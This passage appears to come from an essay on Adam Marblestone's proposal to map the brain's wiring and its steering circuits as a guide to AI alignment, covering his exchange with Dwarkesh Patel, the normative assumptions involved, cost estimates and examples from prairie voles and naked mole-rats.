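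Patel questioned how much a map of the brain's wiring could show, since researchers can see every connection in an artificial network and still can't explain why it is intelligent. Marblestone replied, much as Richards and colleagues had argued, that we can at least describe how the network was designed and trained. Patel answered that we know this because we built the network, not because we found it in the connections. Marblestone conceded that for someone who wants to start from the wiring alone, a map "kind of just doesn't" reveal the learning algorithm. He sees the map as adding a huge number of constraints on hypotheses, many of which are borrowed from AI. On this view, hypotheses about what the brain is learning to do still have to come from a source other than the map.

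Marblestone and Payne are unusually direct in attributing goals to the brain, writing that its deep circuits align an animal's behaviour with "evolutionarily worthwhile long-term goals". As a claim about what selection favoured, this may well be true. To conclude that this is a good design for AI, they also need the normative assumption that at least some of what evolution favoured in mammals is worthwhile by our standards. They have bonding, parenting and play in mind, which are easy to approve of.

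In the *Asterisk* essay, Marblestone cautions that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain is steered might not carry over to an artificial superintelligence. He told Patel that the maps would make little difference if AI transformed the world within a few years, though he thought closer to ten years was more likely. A serious effort, including a map of the human steering subsystem, might cost hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars.

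The animals in the proposal also show why somebody would have to choose among the circuits. A male prairie vole that has bonded with a mate becomes much more aggressive towards strangers. Naked mole-rats cooperate closely within their colony but attack intruders from other colonies, and usually one female breeds while the others remain infertile. Successful maps might help explain the vole's devotion and his aggression equally well, and both may have helped his ancestors raise their young.
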